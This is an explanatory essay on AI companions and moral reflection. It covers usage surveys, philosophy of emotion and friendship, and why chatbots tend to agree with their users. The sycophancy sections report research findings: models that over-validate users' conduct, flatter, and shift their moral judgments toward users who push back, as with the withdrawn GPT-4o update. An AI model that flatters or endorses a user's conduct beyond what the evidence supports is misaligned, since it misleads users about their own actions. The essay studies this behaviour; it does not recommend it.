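# AI companions, moral reflection and the formation of values

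## What are AI companions, and what does moral reflection involve?

An AI companion is a conversational AI system built or used for an ongoing personal relationship. People talk to these systems about their day, their worries and their love lives, as well as their quarrels, regrets and doubts about whether they have behaved badly. The replies tend to favour the person asking. Researchers call this sycophancy when the agreement or flattery goes beyond what the facts or reasons support.

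Philosophers and psychologists have begun to ask how AI companions affect moral reflection, which means examining one's own conduct, feelings and values while being prepared to revise them. People reflect partly alone and partly with friends or relatives who can object. One worry is that an agreeable companion leaves its users more sure of themselves and less practised at moral reflection. On the other hand, a patient listener available at any hour might prompt people to think about things they otherwise wouldn't.

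### Kinds of AI companion

Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, define an AI companion as any AI system that provides companionship to its user, whatever its designer intended and even if the person also uses it for practical purposes. Companionship between people is normally mutual, but Knox and colleagues require only that the bond seem mutual to the user. They take no position on whether the system benefits from it. Their definition covers a wide range of products.

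The most obvious AI companions are dedicated apps such as Replika and Character.AI. Vidler and Middleweek (2026), in *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, describe such apps as chatbots that users customise into partner-like avatars and that companies market for friendship, emotional support and romance. The software company Luka launched Replika in 2017, reportedly as a "digital monument" to a dead friend of its co-founder, Eugenia Kuyda. On Character.AI, users invent characters or talk to existing ones, including celebrities and anime figures. Michael Robb, who studies young people's use of these apps, calls it the most popular companion platform among teenagers. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, after lawsuits alleging links to teenage suicides.

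People were attached to such apps before today's fluent language models existed. Vidler and Middleweek collected 14,081 posts and comments about faults in Replika from its Reddit fan forum, all from before 2021, and found intimate language in half of them. They searched by keyword, so a remark such as "I love the new update" would presumably count too. Even so, many of these users were plainly describing a relationship.

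General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude make up a second and probably much larger group. Their makers sell them for work and information, but people also confide in them. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) found that some people used Replika as a writing assistant and others used ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that among Americans who use AI for social or emotional purposes, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% had used Character.AI.

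Some systems also tailor themselves to one user by storing past conversations and picking up that person's tastes, vocabulary and attitudes. The philosopher Mlonyeni calls this kind of companion a personal AI. Both dedicated apps and general assistants can work this way. Users do some of the tailoring themselves. In the Elon survey, 28% had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat or respond to them, and 16% had customised its personality. Automatic tailoring can happen without the user choosing or noticing it. Knox and colleagues point to research suggesting that a companion that can adjust to a user's personality may have more influence over what that user does.

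### How many people use them, and for what

Estimates of use run from 4% to 72%, depending on whom the pollsters asked and what they counted.

The most careful figures for American adults come from the Pew Research Center. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that 49% use chatbots. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* gives the much smaller shares who use them for support or company, and Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* breaks those shares down by age.

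The Elon survey, from May 2026, found a far higher share: 27% of adult internet users were "AI companion users". Rainie and Husser (2026), who directed it, screened 4,031 people and counted anyone who had used a language model for at least one of seven purposes in the past six months. One of these purposes was to amuse or entertain themselves, which two thirds of the group reported. Only 38% had asked for advice on personal matters, and 20% had used AI for company when lonely. Those groups are about 10% and 5% of all adult internet users, close to what Pew found.

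Estimates for young people vary even more. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) reported that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one regularly. Its definition could include ChatGPT or Claude when used as a companion. McClain, Anderson and colleagues surveyed 13- to 17-year-olds for Pew in autumn 2025, asking about particular uses, and found much lower rates. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, and Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports on a 2026 Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries.

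| Survey | People asked | Advice or support | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | 10% (emotional support or advice) | 4% (companionship) |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults under 30 | 20% (emotional support or advice) | 7% (companionship) |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center, May 2026 | US adult internet users | about 10% (advice on personal matters) | about 5% (when lonely) |
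| McClain and colleagues, autumn 2025 | US teenagers, 13 to 17 | 12% (emotional support or advice) | 16% (casual conversation) |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | US children, 9 to 17 | about 32% (feelings or personal problems) | no figure |
| Gault, on Gallup, 2026 | Ages 15 to 22, 16 countries | 68% (advice) | 33% (as a companion) |

The 32% for American children includes many who have done this only occasionally. Among those who use AI, 37% have discussed feelings or personal problems with it, but only 13% do so at least once a week. Older children are more likely to have done it, including 48% of AI users aged 16 and 17.

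Pollsters have mostly asked about feelings and relationships, so it is harder to say how many users bring moral questions. The closest measures come from the Elon survey, in which 53% of companion users agreed that they turn to AI for advice on handling difficult situations with other people. On a checklist of purposes for which they had ever used AI, 29% of the same people chose problems in their personal relationships and 26% chose problems at work. People often agree with a statement more readily than they tick an item on a checklist, which may explain some of the gap. If 29% is a low estimate and 53% a high one, somewhere between 8% and 14% of American adults online take their difficulties with other people to a chatbot. Some of these conversations are plainly about morality. One respondent described laying out a relationship problem and asking "how to fix it and what did I do wrong?"

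Most of these users still prefer to talk to people. Among Elon's companion users, 59% would rather talk to friends and family, and 11% would rather talk to AI. Only 5% of the children in the Common Sense census would take a personal problem to a chatbot first, while 56% would go to a trusted adult and 32% to a friend. Most users therefore get responses from people as well as from a companion. But 39% of the Elon group had told an AI things they tell nobody else, and on those matters the companion's response may be the only one they get.

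### A broken promise

Suppose someone has promised to help a friend move house. On the morning of the move, they cancel because they are worn out after a bad week at work. The friend struggles through the day short-handed and sends an angry message. That evening, the person who cancelled describes all this to an AI companion and asks who was in the wrong.

A value, as the term is used here, is something a person cares about and considers worth pursuing or protecting. It shows in their feelings, judgments and actions over time. Someone who values keeping promises feels bad about breaking one, thinks less of people who break theirs, and usually keeps their own even when doing so is inconvenient. A person can sincerely profess this value and still lack it in this sense if it never shows in what they feel or do.

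Moral reflection requires more than thinking about the quarrel. A user who rereads the friend's message looking for unfair phrases, or rehearses a defence, is only thinking about it. This becomes reflection when the user would accept an unwelcome answer, such as that they owe an apology or care less about the friendship than they had supposed. A person can do this alone, on a walk or with a diary.

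In joint moral deliberation, two or more people work out together what is right or worth valuing, and each can object and be persuaded. If the user and the friend talked, the friend might come to see how bad the week had been, and the user might see what the friend had been counting on. Asking an expert for a ruling is not joint deliberation, because only the person asking expects to change their mind. Neither is bargaining, because both sides can settle without changing their minds. A companion could therefore help someone reflect, much as a diary does, without taking part in joint deliberation.

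### How values form

People acquire and revise their values by at least three routes, and all of them are open in this small case.

Reasoning is one way people develop their values. A user who has broken a promise to a friend may notice that they would have been furious in the friend's place, and that they can't consistently excuse themselves for something they would blame in others. People also learn from how others respond. Children learn that promises matter largely by seeing that people are hurt when they break them and pleased when they keep them, and adults go on learning this way. The user can learn from the friend's anger how much the promise mattered, in a way they couldn't from any general principle about promising. Habit shapes values too. Aristotle held that people become just by doing just things, and someone who has spent years turning up for friends tends to end up caring about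 turning up. Making excuses can become a habit in the same way.

A companion could influence moral reflection at any of these points. It can supply good or bad arguments. Its replies can feel like another person's response, even though nobody was let down or pleased. And a user who talks to it instead of ringing the friend misses a chance to practise apologising. These possibilities call for different kinds of evidence, because a single conversation might show the effect of an argument or a reassuring reply, while a change of habit would take months to appear.

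### Validating a feeling and endorsing an action

Validation is a response that affirms a user's feelings, views or actions. Much of the disagreement about AI companions is about which of these a reply has affirmed. Someone can accept a reply that affirms a feeling, such as "You were hurt", without accepting one that endorses an action, such as "You were right to lie".

An AI companion can acknowledge a user's feeling, make it understandable, or endorse the moral judgment behind it, and the line between these is not always sharp. If a friend's message has upset the user, telling them that they are upset only acknowledges the feeling. Adding that anyone might be upset by such a message makes the feeling understandable. Telling them they are right to be angry implies that the friend treated them badly, which is a moral judgment about someone who isn't there. Survey questions seldom separate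 these responses. In the Elon survey, 55% of companion users said that AI validates their feelings, which could describe any of the three. The finding that 35% said their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much is more relevant to the worry about moral reflection.

Consider three replies that a companion might give to the user who cancelled.

A validating reply could be, "You'd had an awful week and you needed to rest. A real friend would understand that." This goes from sympathy for a feeling to endorsing the cancellation and criticizing the friend, with no argument connecting them. It also relies entirely on the user's account.

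A companion that withholds judgment might reply, "I've only heard your side, so I can't say who was in the wrong. What do you make of it?" The companion is being honest about how little it has to go on, and it leaves the question with the person who has to live with the answer. This could start the user thinking or leave them where they were. The reply is also somewhat evasive, because the user has admitted breaking a promise at the last minute, and deliberate neutrality may suggest that the case is more evenly balanced than it is.

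A companion could challenge the user by saying, "You were exhausted, and I can see why that message stung. But you had promised, and by that morning it was too late to find anyone else. How would you have felt?" This reply affirms the feeling as fully as the validating reply does but disputes the action, so a companion can disagree without being cold. The challenge may still be mistaken, for example if the friend had said the day before that there were plenty of helpers and the user forgot to mention it. A challenge also does not guarantee reflection, since a user who apologises simply because the companion said so has let the companion decide the question.

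That last possibility is why two questions about AI companions need to be kept separate. The first is whether companions change particular judgments, such as a user's decision about whether an apology is due. The second is whether they change the capacity to reflect, which is the ability and willingness to notice a moral issue, take another person's side of it seriously, and change one's mind. The answers could differ. A flattering reply might talk a user out of one apology without making them any less able to see the next quarrel clearly. A wise companion might steer a user to the right verdict every time, until the user could no longer judge well alone. Researchers can test for a change of judgment in an afternoon by giving different people different replies and comparing their conclusions. To test for a change in capacity, they would have to follow people through months of use and then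 see how those people handle a new quarrel without the companion.

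## Why do AI companions tend to agree with their users?

Most companions run on a large language model, and much of their agreeableness comes from how developers train that model. In pre-training, the model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. In instruction tuning, it learns to imitate example conversations between an assistant and a user. People then compare its replies, and the model learns to produce the kind they like. This last stage is preference training, often called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

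Researchers mostly blame preference training for sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 106 experts, and 89% agreed that it is the primary cause. The argument for this view is simple enough to work through with numbers, but newer evidence suggests that preference training is only part of the explanation.

### How preference training rewards agreement

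When the person who cancelled on a friend asks who was in the wrong, the model writes two replies. One assures the user that a real friend would understand, and the other sympathises but points out the broken promise. A rater picks the better reply. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a reward model, a second system that scores any reply.

Developers commonly turn choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula:

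P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the learned rewards of the two replies, and σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, the formula gives 0.5 and raters should split evenly. The split becomes more uneven as the gap between the rewards grows.

If raters prefer the validating reply to the challenging one 60% of the time, the formula implies that the validating reply's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405.

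The developers then train the language model to maximize reward minus a penalty for departing from the model they started with. Without the penalty, the model could drift into odd text that happens to score well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give the optimal solution in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. It multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(r/λ), where r is the reply's reward and λ is the penalty weight, then rescales the results to add up to one.

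If the original model validates half the time, the odds of validation start at 1 to 1. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training multiplies those odds by e^(0.405/0.1), which is 1.5^10, or about 57.7. After training, the model validates about 98% of the time, although four in ten raters preferred the challenge.

The result depends heavily on the penalty. This table gives the share of validating replies after training, always starting from a model that validates half the time:

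| Raters who prefer validation | Penalty weight 1 | Penalty weight 0.5 | Penalty weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

With a penalty weight of 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. With a lighter penalty, it exaggerates the split, whichever response the raters prefer. If 60% of raters had preferred the challenge, the model with a penalty weight of 0.1 would validate less than 2% of the time.

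The example is idealised, so the 98% figure is not a forecast for any actual product. It assumes that there are only two kinds of reply, that all replies of one kind earn the same reward, that the reward model captures the raters' preferences perfectly, and that training reaches the best solution. Real raters also care about clarity and accuracy, and may well prefer a thoughtful challenge to lazy reassurance.

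Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favour replies that agree with the user. They took factual questions, added a mistaken belief on the user's part, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts and favoured correction on the others. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several replies, agreement became more common on the first group of prompts and less common on the second. The preference for agreement could be stronger for questions about a quarrel between friends, where raters have no known answer to check against, but the experiment didn't include such cases.

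Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters may favour replies that agree with the user. A rater may find the supportive reply kinder, even without sharing the user's opinion, or may hold the same opinion. The researchers conjecture that this second effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. This is the case when a user gives a thumbs up to a companion's account of that user's own quarrel.

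Comparing raters with one another might not reveal a shared liking for reassurance, because if they all lean the same way, their agreement looks like reliability. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same point about biases that come from raters' shared working conditions.

### Evidence that agreement starts earlier

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sycophancy jumps during preference training, as it should if that stage were the main cause. It used three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. On all three tests, the models already had at least 92% of their later sycophancy score before preference training began. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

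One of the tests, ELEPHANT, is close to a companion user's situation. It measures social sycophancy, which is excessive affirmation of the user's actions, perspective or self-image. It includes requests for personal advice and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The three models scored between 41% and 53% after pre-training alone, and between 74% and 84% after instruction tuning. Preference training then changed the scores by no more than about four points, and two of the changes were decreases.

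These models clearly don't behave like the worked example, in which preference training would raise a model's validation rate from 75% to above 99%. Either the preference data favoured agreement less than in the example, or the training pushed the models less strongly towards the preferred replies. The data did favour agreement somewhat, since the preferred replies scored higher on average than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy. But instruction tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training, and those were about as sycophantic.

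This doesn't rule out human preferences as a cause. Larger commercial models that had been through preference training wrote much of the instruction data, so the small models may have copied a habit that raters had encouraged in the larger ones. Results from three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters are also weak evidence about the far larger systems behind products such as ChatGPT.

Yang and colleagues found that the most sycophantic instruction data tended to involve personas and contain cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun". A developer who wants a warm companion with a distinct personality would probably choose similar training examples.

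### What companions add

A system that stores past conversations has more of the user's views to agree with. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models on advice, moral judgment and debate. Giving the models information about the user made their replies more emotionally aligned with the user, but whether it also made their views less independent depended on the role they were playing.

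Background facts about the user can change an AI's moral judgment even when the user hasn't expressed an opinion. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) reports that two older, small models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, rated the same acts differently depending on which of twenty jobs the user appeared to have. GPT-4.1-mini judged cheating most harshly when the user seemed to be a casino pit boss. A companion's verdict may therefore depend partly on whom it is talking to, even without flattery.

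Someone who sets up a companion as a devoted partner has asked for some loyalty, and a devoted partner who keeps finding fault would seem out of character.

Developers may also train companions to be warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, cited by Ye and colleagues, found that training models to be warm and empathetic made them substantially more sycophantic. People often show warmth by agreeing, so a model that learns warmth from ordinary conversation may also learn to agree, even though a companion can be warm without agreeing.

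Models seem to soften their judgment when they address the person concerned. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares models' independent assessments of Reddit posts with their replies to the people who wrote them. When Llama had disagreed with the writer in its independent assessment, it shifted to partial agreement in its reply 46.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% for Claude and 13.2% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 often shifted to taking no side. Complete reversals were rare or absent.

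Companies also have a financial incentive to make companions agreeable. A company that depends on subscriptions or advertising needs people to come back, and people tend to enjoy validation. In Ye and colleagues' survey, 75% of the experts agreed that users prefer sycophantic replies. Yang and colleagues note that developers gain from the extra engagement while users bear most of the risk.

A company can produce an agreeable companion without intending to. Suppose staff try five versions and release the one that people use most. If each version has an even chance of being agreeable, and people always use an agreeable version more than a challenging one, the company will release an agreeable version unless all five are challenging. The chance that it releases an agreeable one is therefore about 97%.

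Companions also usually flatter their users in private. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that when people flatter one another, others are often present and may roll their eyes.

### How far current models bend

Agreeableness can also hurt a company. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because the model had become too sycophantic. The company admitted that some versions were "overly flattering or agreeable", according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that it had given too much weight to short-term signs of approval.

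Developers now report progress. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the technical report that accompanies the model, describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. "Wet blanket" replies, which err in the opposite direction, became slightly more common. Anthropic and OpenAI have written rules against flattery, but Ye and colleagues argue that outsiders still need to check which kinds of sycophancy have declined. For example, OpenAI said it had reduced sycophancy in GPT-5, but the model still scored as substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT's advice questions.

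Two experiments from 2026 measured how far newer models shift their moral judgments towards the user's. In *The Moral Cost of Agreement*, Zhou, Littlejohn and colleagues (2026) gave three versions of GPT-5.4 a set of 25 morally ambiguous scenarios. In one, a financial analyst used unapproved software because he thought it would reduce errors. The models rated each act from −5 (not acceptable) to +5 (acceptable), first with no opinion from the user and then after the user gave a rating of −5, −2, +2 or +5. The researchers repeated every prompt 33 times and measured how much closer the model's rating came to the user's.

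The models moved most reliably towards disapproval. When the user gave a −5, the full-size model's average rating for scenarios about harm fell from −2.35 to −3.79. The two smaller versions moved significantly towards the −5 in four of the five moral areas, and the full-size model did so in three. A +5 did not move the models significantly towards the user in any area. The published results for the full-size model contain some errors, as several of its scores under positive ratings don't match its own averages, but by those averages a +5 moved it by less than half a point. Each moral area had only five scenarios.

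This might suggest that a model will join in condemning someone more readily than it will excuse them, but there is a simpler explanation, which is that the models may have been yielding to any opinion close to their own. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) tested eight models on 78 moral dilemmas. When given an argument for a position one or two points from their own on a seven-point scale, the models closed 30% to 50% of the gap. When the position was four or more points away, they closed only 7% to 24%. In Zhou and colleagues' test, most of the models' initial ratings were already below zero, so −5 was much closer than +5.

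Newer models were less likely to favour an opinion just because it was the user's. When Wang and Koch presented a position as the user's earlier answer, GPT-4o came to favour it over its own in 44% of trials and GPT-5.4 in about 11%. But models most easily accept views slightly kinder to the user than their own, and a person excusing a broken promise is more likely to take such a view than to claim they behaved perfectly.

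Neither experiment involved a user's own conduct or a long relationship. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), which tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash on romantic advice, comes closer. Follow-up questions generally made the replies less validating, but could also bring them closer to the user's moral stance. A user might reasonably take the less validating tone as a sign of independent judgment.

Real conversations show some of the same pattern. Ye and colleagues report that Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of Claude conversations in which the user pushed back and in 9% of those in which the user didn't. Pushback may not cause the difference, since people may argue most about the personal subjects on which Claude is more agreeable anyway.

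### Why researchers disagree about sycophancy

Sycophancy is easiest to identify when a model abandons a correct answer, for example by agreeing with a user who insists that 7 × 8 is 54. Shapira and colleagues limit their formal definition to cases in which the user's belief is false. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with open agreement about facts or logic, and only 11 with open validation of emotions.

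Moral advice can't be checked against a list of correct answers. If the person who cancelled on their friend adds that they had been up all night with a sick child, the companion has a good reason to become more lenient. If it becomes equally lenient when the user adds only "I still think I did nothing wrong", it looks sycophantic. Atwell and colleagues, whose work Ye and colleagues discuss, call a model sycophantic if it moves further towards the user's view than a rational judge would on the same evidence. It is hard to decide how far a rational judge would move, especially when the user's confidence might be weak evidence of something they haven't mentioned.

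ELEPHANT handles the problem in two other ways. It counts a model as sycophantic if it clears someone whom the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, which treats the crowd's verdict as the standard. It also presents some disputes twice, once from each side, and checks whether the model clears the narrator both times. This second test doesn't require knowing who was right, but it could penalise a fair answer, because two people can fall out without either having behaved badly.

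Experts also disagree about how sycophantic particular behaviours are. In Ye and colleagues' survey, 94% called sycophancy a significant problem, but respondents' ratings of 24 behaviours often differed. They largely agreed about unwarranted praise and giving up a correct answer. On average, they rated softened criticism, deference and a soothing tone as close to neutral. Companions do all three routinely, and many users would consider them tactful.

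Du and colleagues try to distinguish sycophancy from empathy, which involves understanding another person's situation as well as responding to their feelings. They describe sycophancy as imitating the response without the understanding. That distinction is hard to apply to a single reply. After saying "That sounds exhausting", a companion could go on to discuss the broken promise honestly or could avoid the subject, so judging the reply requires reading the rest of the conversation.

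How sycophancy is defined affects which models look safe. Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model in SycEval, which tests whether models give up correct answers under pressure, but as the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that a chatbot persona's tendency to give way on facts did not necessarily predict how generously it praised users' work. A developer can therefore truthfully report less sycophancy on factual questions even if its companion is still as likely to take the user's side in a quarrel.

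## What do emotions and shared values contribute when people reflect together?

A user whose AI companion always takes their side misses help with moral reflection that another person might have given. Some philosophers and psychologists think people help mainly by correcting one another's feelings, while others think they help by holding one another to commitments or improving one another's arguments. They also disagree about how much of this a person could do alone.

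### Emotions as evaluations

The person who cancelled on a friend may well have felt guilty, and the friend was angry. Many philosophers think such emotions are evaluations, so that feeling guilty about cancelling means seeing it as wrong, and being angry about it means seeing it as an offence. Nussbaum's *Emotions as Judgments of Value and Importance* defends a strong version of this view, on which emotions are judgments that people and things outside our control matter a great deal.

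In *Emotions and Motivation*, Bennett Helm describes emotions as feelings that are about something. The target of the friend's anger is the person who cancelled their offer to help with the move. Its "formal object" is the evaluation that makes it anger rather than fear, which is that the target is offensive. Its focus is the background concern that explains why the cancellation offended the friend at all, perhaps being able to rely on people. If the friend had hired movers and forgotten the offer, the same message might hardly have bothered them.

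Emotions are evaluations, so they can be mistaken. Helm considers an emotion warranted only if the focus really matters to the person and the target bears on it in the right way, or at least intelligibly seems to. The friend's anger would be unwarranted if the friend knew that the person who cancelled had been in hospital.

People's feelings about something can also have causes unrelated to it. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) describes an experiment in which Haidt and Thalia Wheatley told people under hypnosis that they would feel a pang of disgust on seeing an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". The participants then read six mildly or moderately disgusting stories, and condemned the behaviour more harshly in stories that contained their word.

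Judgments can correct emotions. If I am angry because I believe you stole my car, I should stop being angry when I learn that you didn't. Helm argues that emotions can also correct judgments. Someone walking down an unfamiliar street at night may tell themselves that they are safe and still feel afraid, and the fear may show that the judgment was wishful thinking. In the same way, the person who cancelled might decide that the friend overreacted and still feel guilty. The guilt could be irrational, or it could be a sign that the judgment is false. Telling this person that they have nothing to feel guilty about therefore endorses the cancellation.

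The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and the philosopher Jesse Prinz, whom Helm criticises, give emotions less authority. They treat them as bodily responses that evolution has tuned to dangers, losses and other things that affect our well-being. For Damasio, emotions mainly speed up reasoning by marking options as good or bad. Guilt would then work like an alarm, which a person can ignore after checking what set it off. Helm objects that this can't explain why a lingering emotion should ever count against a judgment someone has already reached. His objection is convincing in the case of the dark street. But a lingering feeling can also be mere habit, and it is hard for the person who has it to tell whether it is, which is one reason to ask somebody else.

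### How people come to share a value

On Helm's account, to care about something is to have a whole pattern of emotions and desires focused on it, so a single feeling doesn't amount to a value. In creatures who can make evaluative judgments, those judgments are part of the pattern too. In Helm's example, a father who cares about having a clean house will be angry when his children track in mud, worried about cleaning it up before the guests arrive, and relieved if he manages it or embarrassed if he doesn't. Each of these feelings commits him to the others, so it would be inconsistent of him to feel the anger but never the worry or relief. He can lapse occasionally, but if he rarely noticed dirt, it would make no sense to say that a clean house mattered to him.

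Conversation can change what people value. Helm imagines that his daughter is afraid of presenting a science project to her whole school. After thinking and talking it over, she judges the presentation to be an exciting chance to learn. This judgment ought to change how she feels. If she is still afraid, she has to rethink the judgment or work on the fear.

Helm's account may look circular, since he says both that emotions make something matter to a person and that they are warranted only if it does matter. He accepts the circle, arguing that neither comes first and that each makes sense only alongside the other. That is a reasonable account of what somebody does value, but it doesn't settle what they ought to value, which Helm treats as a separate question. A man who cared only about his own comfort could have a consistent pattern of emotions, including annoyance whenever a friend complained.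 Checking his feelings against one another wouldn't reveal the problem, so he would need to take seriously someone who cared about something else.

Helm extends the account to groups, as he explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friendship*. Friends can form what he calls a "plural agent" with joint cares, which consist mainly in a pattern of emotions, desires, judgments and actions that connects one person with the other. Two neighbours who each love the same park don't yet share a value in this sense. They might come to share one if one's dismay at a plan to build on the park stirred the other's, and if they then fought the plan together and expected each other to care about the result.

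If friends care jointly about their friendship, then one friend's hurt calls for some response from the other. Indifference would not fit the pattern, much as anger without worry does not fit the father's. If the other friend is indifferent, at least one of them seems to have reason to think again, because either the hurt is excessive or the indifference is a mistake. Mlonyeni's argument about AI companions draws on a similar idea, that people form shared values partly through shared emotion.

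Margaret Gilbert's *Joint Commitment* (2015) starts from commitment instead. Someone who decides to have lunch at a certain café is committed to going, but can change their mind without consulting anyone. Two people form a joint commitment when they openly express their readiness to commit themselves together and both know that they have done so. If Bob asks "Shall we dance?" and Lily replies "Yes! Let's", they have one. Unless they have some special understanding, neither can cancel it alone. Each also has the standing to demand that the other keep to it, and to rebuke the other for failing. If Anna and Marco have agreed to wait for Roberta and Marco starts to leave, Anna has a standing to tell him not to walk away that a passer-by lacks.

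People can also commit jointly to a belief, including the belief that something is valuable. According to De Vecchi (2015), in *The Plural Subject Approach to Social Ontology and the Sharing Values Issue*, this is how Gilbert understands shared values. The parties have to speak and act together as a single believer would, at least in conversation with each other, but they don't all have to be privately convinced. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/Justice 162* gives the example of a reading group. If every member silently thinks a poem is excellent, the group has no view of it yet. Once somebody calls it extraordinary and the others agree, that can become the group's view, even if one of them was only being polite.

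De Vecchi objects that Gilbert treats values like any other object of belief. De Vecchi draws on the philosopher Max Scheler, who held that people grasp values directly through a kind of feeling. On that view, a group whose members all dutifully praised solidarity but never felt its worth would be missing something essential. *How we feel* argues that research on child development counts against Gilbert's related claim that collective emotions require joint commitment.

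Suppose a couple have agreed that hospitality matters to them, and one of them still cooks for guests and says the right things but no longer feels anything about it. They still share the value on Gilbert's account, whereas Helm's account implies that one of them is losing it. Helm's answer seems closer to what people hope for when they say they share values with a friend, and it fits the definition of a value used here, which includes feeling.

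Gilbert's account better explains the friend's complaint about the broken promise. Many people might disapprove of someone cancelling on the morning of a move, but the friend can say "You told me you'd come" and is entitled to an answer. If the promise created a joint commitment, the person who made it couldn't cancel it alone, however tired they were, and a third party couldn't release them from it. Such a commitment can still be a bad one. De Vecchi notes that two criminals who plan a crime together are committed to each other in the same way.

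### What a friend can see

Aristotle thought that friends help people know themselves. He distinguished friendships based on pleasure, usefulness and virtue, and thought that only the last kind was complete. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Helm describes one reading of Aristotle in which a friend in a virtue-based friendship works as a mirror. People know their own characters imperfectly, but they can see in a similar friend what is hard to see in themselves. In John Cooper's interpretation of Aristotle, people are always liable to deceive themselves, so they need a friend's help to judge their own lives accurately.

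Friends help us see ourselves most clearly where they differ from us. If my friend makes a choice that I wouldn't have made, I may wonder whether the difference shows a flaw in me. Someone who often cancels on people might notice that a friend with an equally tiring job never does. The friend doesn't have to say anything to prompt this reflection, but they do need a character and a life of their own.

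Nancy Sherman reads Aristotle as saying that friends live together by sharing in argument and thought, whereas animals do so by sharing a pasture. As she understands him, friends work out together how best to live, and the values they reach belong to both of them. Helm describes this as an ideal that real friendships only approach. He also worries that two people who decided everything jointly might have little autonomy left. The philosopher Shannon Vallor also draws on Aristotle in her account of the virtues people need to live well with new technologies.

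In "Friendship and the Self" (1998), Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett reject the image of a friend as a mirror. They argue that close friends can be very different and that the image makes the friend too passive. Lippitt, in *Cracking the mirror* (2007), likewise says that people often wrongly assume friendship depends largely on likeness. Cocking and Kennett hold that friends shape each other in two ways. The first is direction, a readiness to take up an interest because it is a friend's. Someone with no interest in opera might go with a friend and come to love it. The second is interpretation, a readiness to see oneself as the friend does. Someone might learn from a friend's admiration that they are tenacious, or from a friend's amusement that they fuss too much about fairness, and change as a result.

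For Cocking and Kennett, a friend helps to form a person's character, whereas Aristotle's friend reveals a character that is already there. The friend who struggled through the move might say, "You always do this when you're tired, and then you avoid me for a month." The person who cancelled may never have connected the two habits, but can now start to recognise the pattern and perhaps break it.

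This influence has to run both ways. In *Intimate Relations*, Baltzly and Kennett compare friendship with psychotherapy. Like a friend, a client is open to the other person's direction and interpretation, but the therapist isn't open to the client's in return, and the two are working towards the set goal of helping the client get better. They also answer the objection that many close friends hardly seem to change each other. They imagine Dan and Bill, who have played pool on Thursdays for years and never try anything new at each other's suggestion. Baltzly and Kennett concede that mutual shaping tends to settle down over time. Cocking and Kennett had earlier replied that it can't be entirely absent even then, because a friend who had no interpretation of Dan's interests couldn't tell when something serious was at stake for him.

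It is less clear why anyone should accept a friend's interpretation. Helm suggests that we ought to give a friend's view of us some weight because of the friendship, while remaining free to reject it. If truth were the only reason to accept that view, a perceptive stranger's would do as well, but accepting it simply because a friend offered it seems to give friends too much control.

None of this ensures that friends improve each other. Baltzly and Kennett open with the example of Bob, who lies to the police for Amanda, the woman he loves, after she steals her employer's payroll. They think love gives Bob a real reason to lie, although they accept that lying is morally wrong. For similar reasons, a loyal friend may excuse a broken promise they ought to criticise.

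### How much people change their minds alone

Haidt's social intuitionist model gives a psychological explanation of why friends have so much influence. He holds that moral judgments usually come from intuitions, sudden feelings that something is good or bad, and that people look for reasons afterwards. He and his colleagues told people about an adult brother and sister who had sex once, in secret, used two forms of contraception, and were not harmed. Most people condemned it at once. When they ran out of reasons, many said they just knew it was wrong.

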